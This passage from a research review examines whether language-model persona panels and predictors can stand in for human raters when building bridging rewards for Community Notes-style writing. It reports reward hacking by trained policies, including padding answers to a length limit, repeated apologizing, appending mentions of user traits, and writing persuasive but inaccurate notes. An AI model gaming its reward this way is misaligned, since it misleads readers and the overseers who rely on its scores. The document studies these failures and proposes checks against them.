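Suppose the procedure must choose five statements to represent 100 people. It looks for the statement that a group of 20 would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it, and repeats this with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the finished list has a property they call balanced justified representation. Here, this means that if any 20 people would all rate some possible statement 4 or higher, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate 4 or higher. The same holds for any other rating.

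The proof assumes that the language model answers both kinds of query perfectly. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the model makes errors, and they prove a weaker one. They call discriminative queries β-accurate if every predicted rating is within β of the true one. As β and the errors in the generative queries grow, a neglected group must be larger, or prefer its alternative by a wider margin, before the guarantee protects it.

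This is an improvement, but the error bound β must hold for every person and every possible statement, and no test on a sample can establish that. If a model is nearly always within one point on a five-point scale but misreads one sarcastic opinion by four points, β is 4 and the guarantee is useless. Boehmer and colleagues use GPT-4o, whose β is unknown, to answer the queries.

The procedure can still work well. In a pilot by Fish and colleagues, 100 US residents wrote about abortion policy, and the program produced five statements from their answers. The team then matched each statement to 20 people in a new sample of 100, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Each statement only had to suit a fifth of the sample, which is easier than finding one text that both sides of the abortion debate approve of. This result also tests only the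 finished list. Fish and colleagues checked the individual predictions separately and describe them as accurate.

### Do simulated people answer like their originals?

The best-known evidence for detailed personas comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built agents from what they said about themselves there and elsewhere. The agents reproduced participants' answers to a large US social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, an agent would match 68%.

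Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* why figures like this can mislead. When 80% of people answer yes to a question, a program that predicts yes for everybody is right 80% of the time without using any information about individuals. They therefore subtract the average answer to each question from both the real and the predicted answers, then measure how well the predictions match each person's deviation from the average.

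They applied this measure to published predictions from four datasets. Two of the datasets involve "digital twins", models of particular people based on long records of their earlier survey answers.

| Dataset | Share of the variation in personal deviations that the predictions explain |
|---|---|
| Digital twins, new studies | 4.4% |
| Digital twins, held-out survey questions | 5.3% |
| US election survey | 10.8% |
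| 210 social science experiments | 1.8% |

In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. People's inconsistency does not fully explain this. In one of the twin studies, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations from the average persisted. No predictor could explain more than that stable part. The twins in that study explained 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of the stable part.

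Ahn and colleagues then split the stable variation in two. Only about a tenth of it comes from some people giving higher answers than others to nearly every question, much as some Community Notes raters are more lenient. The rest is specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. A bridging score depends on this question-specific part because the note intercept excludes leniency, and the twins recovered only about a tenth of that part.

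The twins did much better on politics, recovering about a quarter of the question-specific signal on ten questions about people's own support for policies, compared with about 1% on the other 29 questions. A persona panel may therefore predict political disagreements better than the averages suggest, and disagreements about tone, humour or trust in sources much worse.

Predictions improve slowly as the model gets more information about the person. In the new studies, the share of personal deviations that the predictions explained rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. A simple regression on the same records reached 9.0%, though it could also learn from other people's answers to the same question. Fine-tuning the model on human answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the fine-tuned model recovered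 less than half as much of the question-specific signal as before, so a panel can show a realistic amount of disagreement without correctly predicting who disagrees.

The raters' average answer is a hard baseline to beat, but developers can't calculate it for a new text that nobody has rated. A language model that predicts averages well is therefore still useful for new texts. However, an ordinary reward model also predicts general appeal, and developers build a panel to learn which raters would dissent.

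*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) is closer to the task of a reward model. A language model is given up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements and predicts that person's labels for helpfulness or harmlessness. On items where at least two of three annotators agreed, it was right 52.7% of the time for helpfulness, compared with 46.4% for always guessing the annotator's most common label. For harmlessness it did slightly worse than that guess, at 49.0% against 50.2%. Replacing the eight examples with another annotator's lowered accuracy by about four points on both tasks, so the model does learn a little about the individual.

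In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared language models with simpler statistical methods fitted to human data from several domains. No language model beat the best of these methods at predicting individuals, and more capable models did not close the gap.

### Flattened groups

Simulated groups also tend to be too uniform. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins had similar average scores to the people they simulated but consistently varied less. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which simulated samples flattened or caricatured social groups.

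In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) give the most detailed account of how this happens. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a description of each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the respondent had also answered.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
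|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the persona, as a share of human variation | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Independent directions in which answers vary | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

People with the same description often disagree, because a description explains only about a fifth of the variation in their answers. The models gave close to the typical answer for each description, so personas with the same description rarely disagreed. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, which can occur even when answers vary widely overall. Their figures imply that Gemini's answers varied almost 90% as much as people's, but most of that variation was between types of people. Repeated runs restored little of the missing disagreement, adding only 12% of the variation found among people with similar descriptions.

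The models also relied heavily on a few facts. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third in people's. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential fact from the description, the next most influential one usually took its place. A panel built this way will contain few simulated raters with unusual combinations of views, such as a religious voter who wants open borders. Their ratings can show whether a text appeals widely or only to the two standard camps.

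How much damage this does depends on the aggregation rule. With two camps and no penalty, the note intercept is the midpoint between the camps' average ratings, minus the general tendency μ. A panel can therefore get the intercept right without reproducing the variety within each camp, as long as the camp averages are right. Suppose μ is 0.2 and raters vote either "helpful" or "not helpful".

| | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Intercept |
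|---|---|---|---|
| Real raters | 80% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Panel that exaggerates both sides equally | 95% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Panel that exaggerates one side's objections | 80% | 10% | 0.25 |

The intercept is still reliable if the models exaggerate the divide evenly, but not if they stereotype one side. Suchecki and Florès found that the models exaggerate some differences between personas and mute others, so developers can't count on the exaggeration being even. Simulated group averages are not reliable either. In C. Wang's simulation of the same survey, which Suchecki and Florès cite, adding each person's country to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to only 0.52.

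Persona panels work less well with rules that protect the least satisfied people. Ten of 50 conservatives might strongly object to a text while the other 40 mildly approve. If 50 conservative personas all return the typical answer, none of them will object, and the text will pass a test designed to catch such objections.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

A developer could skip the panel and add a description of a group to the prompt of an existing reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whether this works, and whose opinions reward models favour by default, on seven open models. For each survey question, Elle scored every answer option with the reward model, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of different social groups.

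The overall match with people depended mostly on the model, ranging on PRISM from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 means identical percentages. But the groups matched best were largely the same across models. When 60 groups in US opinion surveys were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. Swapping one of these reward models for another, or averaging them, would therefore leave much of the bias in place.

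A reward model that scores all the options about equally will appear to have evenly divided opinions, so the measure will place it closest to groups whose opinions are evenly divided. Some of the ranking may come from this rather than from agreement with a group's views.

Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from their biases. The models also gave high scores to stereotyped answers on tests designed to detect stereotyping, although the stereotypes differed from model to model. Reward models are trained to score answers for an unspecified rater, so learning what a description of a rater implies does little to improve their performance in training. It would help more if they were trained on ratings from identified people, as in jury learning.

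### Shared errors

A panel of 100 personas seems to offer 100 opinions, but they all come from one model. If that model misreads a joke, it may misread it for every persona. Suppose the errors in the predicted ratings all have the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The average of n predictions is then as precise as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

predictions with independent errors.

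| Correlation between errors | 10 personas | 100 personas | 1,000 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the personas' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, 100 personas carry about as much information as two independent raters, and no number of personas can exceed 1/ρ, which is two. Averaging their 100 predictions cuts the typical error only to 71% of a single persona's, whereas independent errors would cut it to a tenth. Similar ratings don't by themselves mean correlated errors, because personas that all approve of a text have made no error if the real people would approve of it too.

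*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation on a task with right and wrong answers. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

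More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each of which was right more than 90% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The paper's main panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

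That panel also offers some indirect evidence on persona prompts, which are different prompts for the same model. On one dataset, two prompts for one model produced errors no more alike than those of different models, but on another the errors were clearly more alike. Neither study used personas, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A developer with real ratings of some texts could measure the figure directly by subtracting each matched person's rating from the persona's prediction and correlating the differences across texts.

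Reporting the number of personas as a sample size overstates precision. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses human answers to determine how many simulated answers a survey can include before its stated uncertainty becomes too small. For yes-or-no questions, that number also measures how many human respondents the model can stand in for.

Combining judges in training can also work less well than using the better judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using other language models to score its answers against a list of criteria. These judges assessed quality rather than playing different people. Training with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge gave a test score of 0.338, and training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone gave 0.296. Training with the plain average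 of the two judges gave 0.307.

The average became useful when Liu and colleagues ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most, which raised the score to 0.347. Ignoring such answers would be a mistake for bridging, where the personas represent opposing camps. Strong disagreement between judges of quality suggests that one of them is wrong, but between these personas it may mean that the text divides people. Such texts need a low reward so that the policy stops writing them.

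The same experiments show how a policy exploits a preference that judges share. Before training, 4% of its answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, 16% to 97% did, depending on the judge.

### The case for persona panels

Persona panels can still be useful even if most of these results are right. Suchecki and Florès reject them as stand-ins for individuals but recommend them for exploring the likely direction of opinion, testing questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population. Rankings can be quite accurate even when individual predictions are not. They cite work by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated shoppers ranked the products' appeal about 90% as reliably as repeated human surveys would. Choosing among drafts is also a ranking task, but drafts can divide people along political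 lines, unlike toothpaste.

Another advantage of personas is that a developer can include people whom the existing rating data leave out, because a persona needs only a description. By contrast, a new Community Notes contributor has no meaningful rater factor, and a learned vector requires past choices. However, the results from the World Values Survey suggest that predictions can be worst for underrepresented groups, so it is hard to know whether the added personas represent the people they describe. A small set of real answers can help. In the Korean study, it cut the error for groups defined by age and sex by about 70%.

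Written personas are also easier to inspect than a list of numbers. A person can read a SynthesizeMe persona and object to it, and the participants in the reflective dialogues knew what they were teaching the system. This partly answers the complaint that predicted jurors never agreed to vote. The dialogues took about 16 to 18 minutes on average, which is reasonable to ask of a panel of 100 people but not of 10,000.

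Persona panels cost less than human raters but require more computation than other predictors. In the earlier training example with 160,000 texts, a panel of 100 would require 16 million predictions from a large language model. A reward model with a learned vector for each rater processes each text once and uses a little arithmetic to compute every rater's score. Blair and colleagues warn that querying a language model throughout training can become too expensive, and suggest having it write a simpler reward function instead.

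Screening drafts with a persona panel avoids most of the human ratings. If 100 drafts each need ten ratings, people must supply 1,000, but if the panel first picks the ten most promising drafts, people need to supply only 100. The panel doesn't have to predict anyone's vote exactly, as long as it usually keeps the good drafts. However, human raters never see the good drafts it rejects. Having people rate a few rejected drafts, chosen at random, would add few ratings and would show how often the panel wrongly rejects drafts and whether those drafts tend to be ones that a particular group would have liked.

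## Whether predicted scores hold when texts, raters and times change

Every predictor described so far was trained on judgements that a particular group of people made about a particular set of texts during a limited period. Developers then apply it to a language model's new drafts, often for other raters and at a later date. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between training data and use distribution shift. For predicted bridging scores, the evidence is uneven across changes in texts, raters and time.

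### New texts, new raters, later dates

A policy in training writes texts unlike those in the rating data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) warns that this mismatch can degrade both the reward model and the policy. For Community Notes, the closest evidence is Li and Bakker's field test, in which raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones at the centre of the political axis. The advantage was clear on posts about health or conspiracy theories, but small or unreliable on posts about AI-generated content. It was also larger for text-only posts than for posts with images or videos. A predictor trained on human notes could learn some of this from features such as neutral wording and good sources, but not how raters respond to the "AI-written" label, which human notes don't carry. X's public data now contain many AI notes with real ratings,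 but there seems to be no published test of a per-rater predictor on them.

The raters can also differ from those in the data. Lee and colleagues' method was less than one percentage point worse for new raters than for familiar ones on all three of their datasets, but the new raters came from the same populations. A harder test would be to train a model on raters in one country and predict bridging scores in another, and no such test seems to exist. De and colleagues recruited survey participants from a different population. The predicted scores were above 0.40 and the measured score was 0.32, but the drop has several possible causes besides the change of raters.

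Predicted scores can become outdated as opinions and events change. A note stating that no official has confirmed a politician's death may be helpful one day and wrong the next, yet a predictor that reads only the text will give it the same score on both days. De and colleagues tested their network on ratings made later than those it had learned from, but did not report how its accuracy changed as the gap grew. Miller and colleagues matched their training data to live use, but did not measure how quickly the predictions lose accuracy.

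A developer has to measure these shifts separately because they need different remedies. For example, fresh ratings from the same volunteers would help with new kinds of text but not with groups missing from the volunteer pool.

### Which errors move the intercept

How much a wrong prediction matters depends on whether both sides share the error. Suppose a panel gives equal weight to raters at +1 and raters at −1, and the average errors in their predicted ratings are e₊ and e₋. Under plain least squares,

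error in the note intercept = (e₊ + e₋)/2, and

error in the note factor = (e₊ − e₋)/2.

| Average error at +1 | Average error at −1 | Error in the intercept | Error in the note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| +0.10 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

Errors in opposite directions for the two sides cancel out of the intercept, as they do when persona panels exaggerate both sides equally. The most damaging errors for a bridging reward are therefore mistakes about general appeal, such as giving too much credit for polished prose or a long list of links. A language model can easily add such features to any text.

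Li and Bakker's results show how the same error can make a predicted score too low or too high, depending on who is on the panel. Suppose a predictor treats AI notes like human ones, and their fitted curve correctly describes how raters' responses to the two differ. Raters with factors of −0.5 and +0.5 would rate an AI note 0.100 and 0.013 higher than predicted, so the predicted intercept for a panel of these raters would be about 0.06 too low. At −1 and +1, the differences are 0.001 and −0.173, so the predicted intercept would be about 0.09 too high. The curve is uncertain at the extremes, but the example shows why a developer can't correct for machine-written text by adding the same constant to every panel's predicted score.

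### Why the best of many candidates disappoints

Choosing the text with the highest predicted score favours texts whose scores were overestimated, even if the predictor is right on average. De and colleagues' predicted intercepts differed from the real ones by 0.09 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11 if the errors are normally distributed. Suppose 100 candidates have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.11.

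The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.11²) = 0.149. The highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be 0.37 better than the average candidate. True differences account for only 45% of the variance in the predictions (0.10² divided by 0.149²), so the winner is really about 0.17 better, and the remaining 0.20 is luck. If the average candidate has a true score of 0.20, the winner has a predicted score of 0.57 and a true score of about 0.37, just below X's threshold of 0.40.

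Selection is still worthwhile, since a draft picked at random would gain nothing. Generating more candidates also keeps helping, though slowly. With 1,000 candidates, the winner appears 0.48 better than average but is actually 0.22 better.

The candidates for one post usually have the same topic and author, so their errors are probably correlated. In the next table, the total error stays at 0.11 while that correlation varies.

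| Correlation between errors | Winner's apparent advantage | Winner's real advantage | Typical error common to all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

An error that all candidates share doesn't change their order, so selection works better when more of the error is shared. But the shared error still raises or lowers the winner's predicted score, which can change the result when a developer compares that score with a fixed threshold.

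Errors are worse when they depend on a feature that only some candidates have. If the predictor gives too much credit for official-looking links, drafts with such links will win too often. Best-of-n selection can only choose among existing drafts, but a policy trained on the predictor's scores learns to put the links in every draft.

### Over-optimization

With independent normal errors, stronger selection never makes the real score fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that it can fall in practice. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They trained other reward models to predict its choices, optimized policies against those models, and tracked both the predicted and gold scores. The predicted score kept rising, while the gold score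 rose, levelled off and then fell.

For best-of-n, they found that the gain in the gold score roughly followed

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors overtake them. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

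Choosing the best of n drafts shifts the output distribution away from the original model's by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 drafts. Reinforcement learning makes many small updates and can shift it much further. A reward model that works well for choosing among 100 drafts, as in Supernotes, may therefore fail as a training target.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the same problem in a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this by apologizing persistently, until training collapsed. Both this reward model and Gao and colleagues' gold model gave each answer a single score regardless of who was reading, so neither case shows whether predicting several people's judgements makes a reward harder to exploit.

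### Rewards that depend on who is judging

A reward model that uses information about the rater gives the policy something extra to exploit. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to suit users described by a written persona. They reported "severe" reward hacking with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. The policy learned to end its answers with a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised the reward a great deal but improved the answers little. A policy trained for bridging could similarly mention each side's concerns without addressing them.

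Zhu and colleagues replaced the single score with a reward model that writes a critique and then rates helpfulness, personalization and naturalness. The policy revises its answers in response to the critiques and learns from both versions. The 7-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 53% under the older method to 64%. Language models supplied the training labels and judged the results, although the main judge agreed reasonably well with three human experts. The team acknowledges that superficial cues misled both a language-model judge and the original reward model.

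*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports that a reward model adapted with about 50 examples can steer a policy towards one user's preferences. A bridging reward must instead satisfy people who want different things. The closest test of this comes from personal advice, where chatbots tend to side with the user in a dispute more often than people would. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* by training a model on the predicted reactions of everyone involved.

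Their program prompts Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to list who else has a stake in the user's situation, and keeps the three most relevant people. The model being trained writes ten answers. A frozen copy of Qwen3-8B classifies each answer as supporting the user or pushing back, then acts as a persona panel, playing the user and each stakeholder in turn and accepting or vetoing that stance. Training favours answers that the panel accepts unanimously over answers that at least one member vetoes.

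Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows how often the model's answers endorsed the user's action, counting only answers that took a clear position.

| | General advice questions | Statements of intent to cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| After round 1 | 83.4% | 9.2% |
| After round 2 | 70.1% | 4.1% |
| After round 3 | 45.0% | 2.7% |
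| Target | 49.6% (human answers) | 0% |

On advice questions, the model's endorsement rate was still falling when it dropped below the human rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this is over-optimization and that further rounds would make the model too critical. That is plausible, but they report no fourth round, and the model's rate of 45.0% is within the margin of error of the human rate. They had chosen the settings by comparing the model with human answers to a separate set of questions, and could not have determined from the simulated reactions alone when to stop.

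Training also had the unintended effect of making the model sometimes reply as though it were one of the stakeholders, describing hurt feelings as its own. This happened in 26.7% of answers to the harmful statements, and an extra round of training reduced the rate to 4.9%.

The simulated stakeholders had some effect, since endorsement on advice questions stayed high, at 88.9%, when the team had the model pick the better of two answers without consulting them. However, no real stakeholder judged any of the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the predicted vetoes were right. In the first round, the panel vetoed 84% of answers that challenged the user and 85% of those that endorsed the user. By the third round, it vetoed 68% and 75%, respectively. The panel's growing preference for criticism may explain the trend, though the intervals overlap.

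No one seems to have published a study in which they trained a policy on predicted note intercepts and had people from both sides rate its outputs as training progressed.

### A test on later years and new fields

The most extensive evidence on time and topic comes from predicting scientific citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, then used it as the reward for a policy that proposes research ideas. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, the name Li and colleagues also gave their proposal for Community Notes. But Tong and colleagues predict the combined result directly, without using information about who cited a paper. Their reward therefore measures popularity rather than bridging, since a paper cited heavily by one school of thought can have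 the same count as one cited by several rival schools.

The training data contain 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, matched by field and date. The model's input is limited to titles, abstracts and dates. Tong and colleagues presented each test pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3.

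| Test | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores instead of citations | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| Physics, after training on all fields | 51.8% → 74.1% | 64.4% → 81.2% |
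| Physics, after training on computer science only | 51.8% → 60.6% | 64.4% → 70.9% |

The Qwen3 models were as accurate on papers from 2025 as on earlier ones, and Tong and colleagues conclude that the learned judgement carries over to future papers. But four older Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, were 7 to 8 points less accurate on the 2025 papers, though they still beat their untrained versions. The test also extends only about a year ahead, and early citations may not reflect a paper's lasting influence.

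Training helped less in fields the models had not seen. Models trained only on computer science gained about 40% as much accuracy in physics as models trained on every field. If the same is true of raters' judgements, a predictor trained mostly on notes about politics could lose much of its advantage on notes about medicine, even when all the notes come from the same month.

To train the policy, Tong and colleagues had it write several ideas in response to a paper. The reward model compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. An error that raises all the ideas' scores equally therefore doesn't affect the rewards, just as it doesn't affect best-of-n. A panel of three language models chose the trained 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas over the untrained one's 81.5% of the time. For source papers published after the training period, the figure was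 83.0%.

Most of that gain did not depend on citation data. With an untrained Qwen3 model as the reward model, the win rates were already 73.0% and 70.5%. Language models also judged the results, and they may give high scores to the same impressive-sounding proposals as the reward model. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas. Their tests show that the reward model predicts reactions to papers people wrote, but give little evidence that it predicts reactions to ideas from a policy trained to raise its scores.

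### Bland notes

Raters on both sides might really approve of the "optimally inoffensive" style that Li and colleagues feared, so the predictions could be accurate and the result still undesirable. Readers would get similar, cautious notes on every subject, and human writers with a more distinctive voice might find it harder to compete. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether notes on X have become more alike since AI writers arrived.

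The advice experiments suggest that whether a model gives bland answers depends on the reward used to train it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to prefer neutral answers. It took a clear position on only 0.6% of the statements of harmful intent and often comforted the user instead. When a user told it about an affair, for example, it said their feelings were valid and did not address the cheating. The model trained on stakeholder vetoes took a position 85.5% of the time. Requiring everyone's acceptance therefore doesn't always produce evasive text, at least when the simulated stakeholders can object to an answer that avoids the issue.

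Li and colleagues' remedy was to reward novelty as well as high predicted scores. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related idea, rewarding perspectives that don't repeat one another. The method's best score on an automatic measure of how well answers cover human viewpoints was 47.2, compared with 21.0 for the same model with prompting alone. That comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of this reward, and covering several viewpoints in one answer is different from writing varied notes.

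A novelty reward can also encourage strange or irrelevant text. One precaution would be to apply it only to drafts that already have a high predicted score, so that a bad note cannot score well just because it is novel.

### Persuasive but inaccurate notes

Li and colleagues describe another risk, "helpfulness hacking", that is harder to detect. A writer trained for approval may learn to produce notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Real raters might approve of these notes too, in which case the predictor has made no mistake, and adding more ratings to the training data would reinforce the problem.

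Text that raters approve of has usually been accurate in the past. According to Miller and colleagues, Allen and co-authors examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. But the people who wrote those notes were not optimizing them against a model of the raters, so that accuracy rate may not hold for text from a policy optimized to earn approval.

The obvious remedy is to check accuracy separately, for example by opening the cited pages. A note should receive no reward unless it passes this check. If passing only added 0.10 to the reward, a false note with a predicted intercept 0.15 higher than a true note's would still receive the higher reward.

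Li and colleagues also propose helping human raters by having one AI system look for faults in a note and another defend it, with the rater judging the exchange. They acknowledge that these assistants could make the same mistakes as the AI writers. But if the ratings improved, predictors trained on them would too.

### Uncertainty penalties

Over-optimization leads a policy towards texts that the reward model scores unreliably, so a developer can subtract a penalty from the predicted score when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose Note A has a predicted intercept of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.12, and Note B has 0.40 with a standard error of 0.03. Subtracting one standard error leaves 0.33 for A and 0.37 for B, so B ranks higher.

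*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures uncertainty by how much three simulated annotators disagree about the reward. This measure is unsuitable for bridging, where disagreement may only mean that the note divides people. The intercept already reflects that split, so subtracting the disagreement would count it twice. And if a misleading note fools every annotator, they agree and the penalty is zero.

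A better measure is how much the predicted intercept varies across several separately trained predictors. *PIRA* (2025) lists such ensembles among the standard defences, along with limits on how far a policy may move from its starting point. It notes that these limits often leave some of the policy's potential unused. An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its predictors share, so finding one requires new human judgements.

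### Correcting predictions with a few real ratings

A small random sample of real ratings can correct the average of a much larger set of predictions. Survey statisticians call the basic form a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers know related methods as prediction-powered inference. The general formula is

corrected average = R + λ(P_all − P_sample).

R is the average real score in the sample, P_sample is the average predicted score for the same texts, and P_all is the average predicted score for all the texts. The constant λ determines how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

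Suppose a policy writes 10,000 notes with an average predicted intercept of 0.45. The developer picks 100 at random and has people on both sides rate them. These 100 notes have an average predicted intercept of 0.46 but a real average of 0.34, so the predictor overrates them by 0.12 on average. With λ = 1, the corrected average for all 10,000 notes is 0.34 + 0.45 − 0.46 = 0.33.

The best value of λ depends on the predictor's accuracy. The next table uses the earlier standard deviations, 0.10 for true scores and 0.11 for errors, and ignores noise in the real ratings.

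| Method | λ | Standard error of the estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| Real ratings only | 0 | 0.010 |
| Full correction | 1 | 0.011 |
| Best weight | 0.45 | 0.007 |

With such a weak predictor, the full correction is slightly worse than ignoring the predictions. With the best weight, 100 rated notes are as informative as about 180 without predictions. This reduction in the number of ratings needed is useful but modest, and it grows if the predictor becomes more accurate.

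The developer should also compare predicted and real ratings on each side. In the example, suppose μ is 0.2, the predicted average ratings are 0.68 on the left and 0.64 on the right, and the real ones are 0.64 and 0.44. The intercept is 0.12 too high, but the overall correction would hide the fact that most of the error comes from the right.

This method works only if the sample is random, but volunteers on X choose what to rate. A developer would need to assign notes to raters or adjust for how likely each note was to receive ratings. They would also need to interpret X's own scores carefully, because the algorithm's penalty on notes with few ratings could explain part of any gap.

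The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't show which of the other 9,900 notes the predictor overrated, so the policy would still receive too high a reward for them. To fix that, the developer has to add the new ratings to the reward model's training data and repeat the process as the policy changes.

### Measuring faithfulness during training

Some studies track whether a reward keeps measuring the same thing as a policy learns to maximize it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy's answers to questions unlike those in training, using both the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge. It checks whether the gap between the two scores grows over time, because a constant bias in either judge would not affect that growth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models as its reference and counts a criterion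 as met only if all three agree. Both studies treat their reference judges as better than the training judge but still fallible.

A similar test for bridging would use ratings from people whose positions on the axis of disagreement are known as the reference. The developer would save the policy at six points, including one before training starts, and have each version write notes for the same 200 posts. Ten people from each side would rate each note without knowing which version wrote it. That requires 24,000 ratings, a small fraction of the 1.6 million in the earlier training example.

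At each point, the developer would compare the average predicted intercept with the real one and do the same for each side's ratings. It would also be useful to calculate the share of notes with a predicted score above 0.40 and a real score below it. If the standard deviation is 0.4 for individual ratings and 0.11 for prediction errors, the standard error of the average gap at each point is about 0.01. The developer could then just detect the gap widening by 0.03 between two points.

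The same test could separate the effects of new texts, new raters and later dates. Half of the posts would come from the period covered by the training data and half from later months. Within each half, half of the raters would be people whose past votes the predictor had learned from. If the gap grows as the policy trains, even for familiar raters and older posts, the policy's new texts are probably the cause. If the gap is larger from the start for unfamiliar raters or later posts, the cause is probably the change in raters or dates.

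The developer should also run the test with a policy trained on a single general quality score. If people on both sides like that policy's notes just as much, the predicted panel has added nothing. If the policy trained on the predicted panel does better at first, but its real score then falls while its predicted score rises, the developer should return to the version with the highest real score and collect new ratings before training further.
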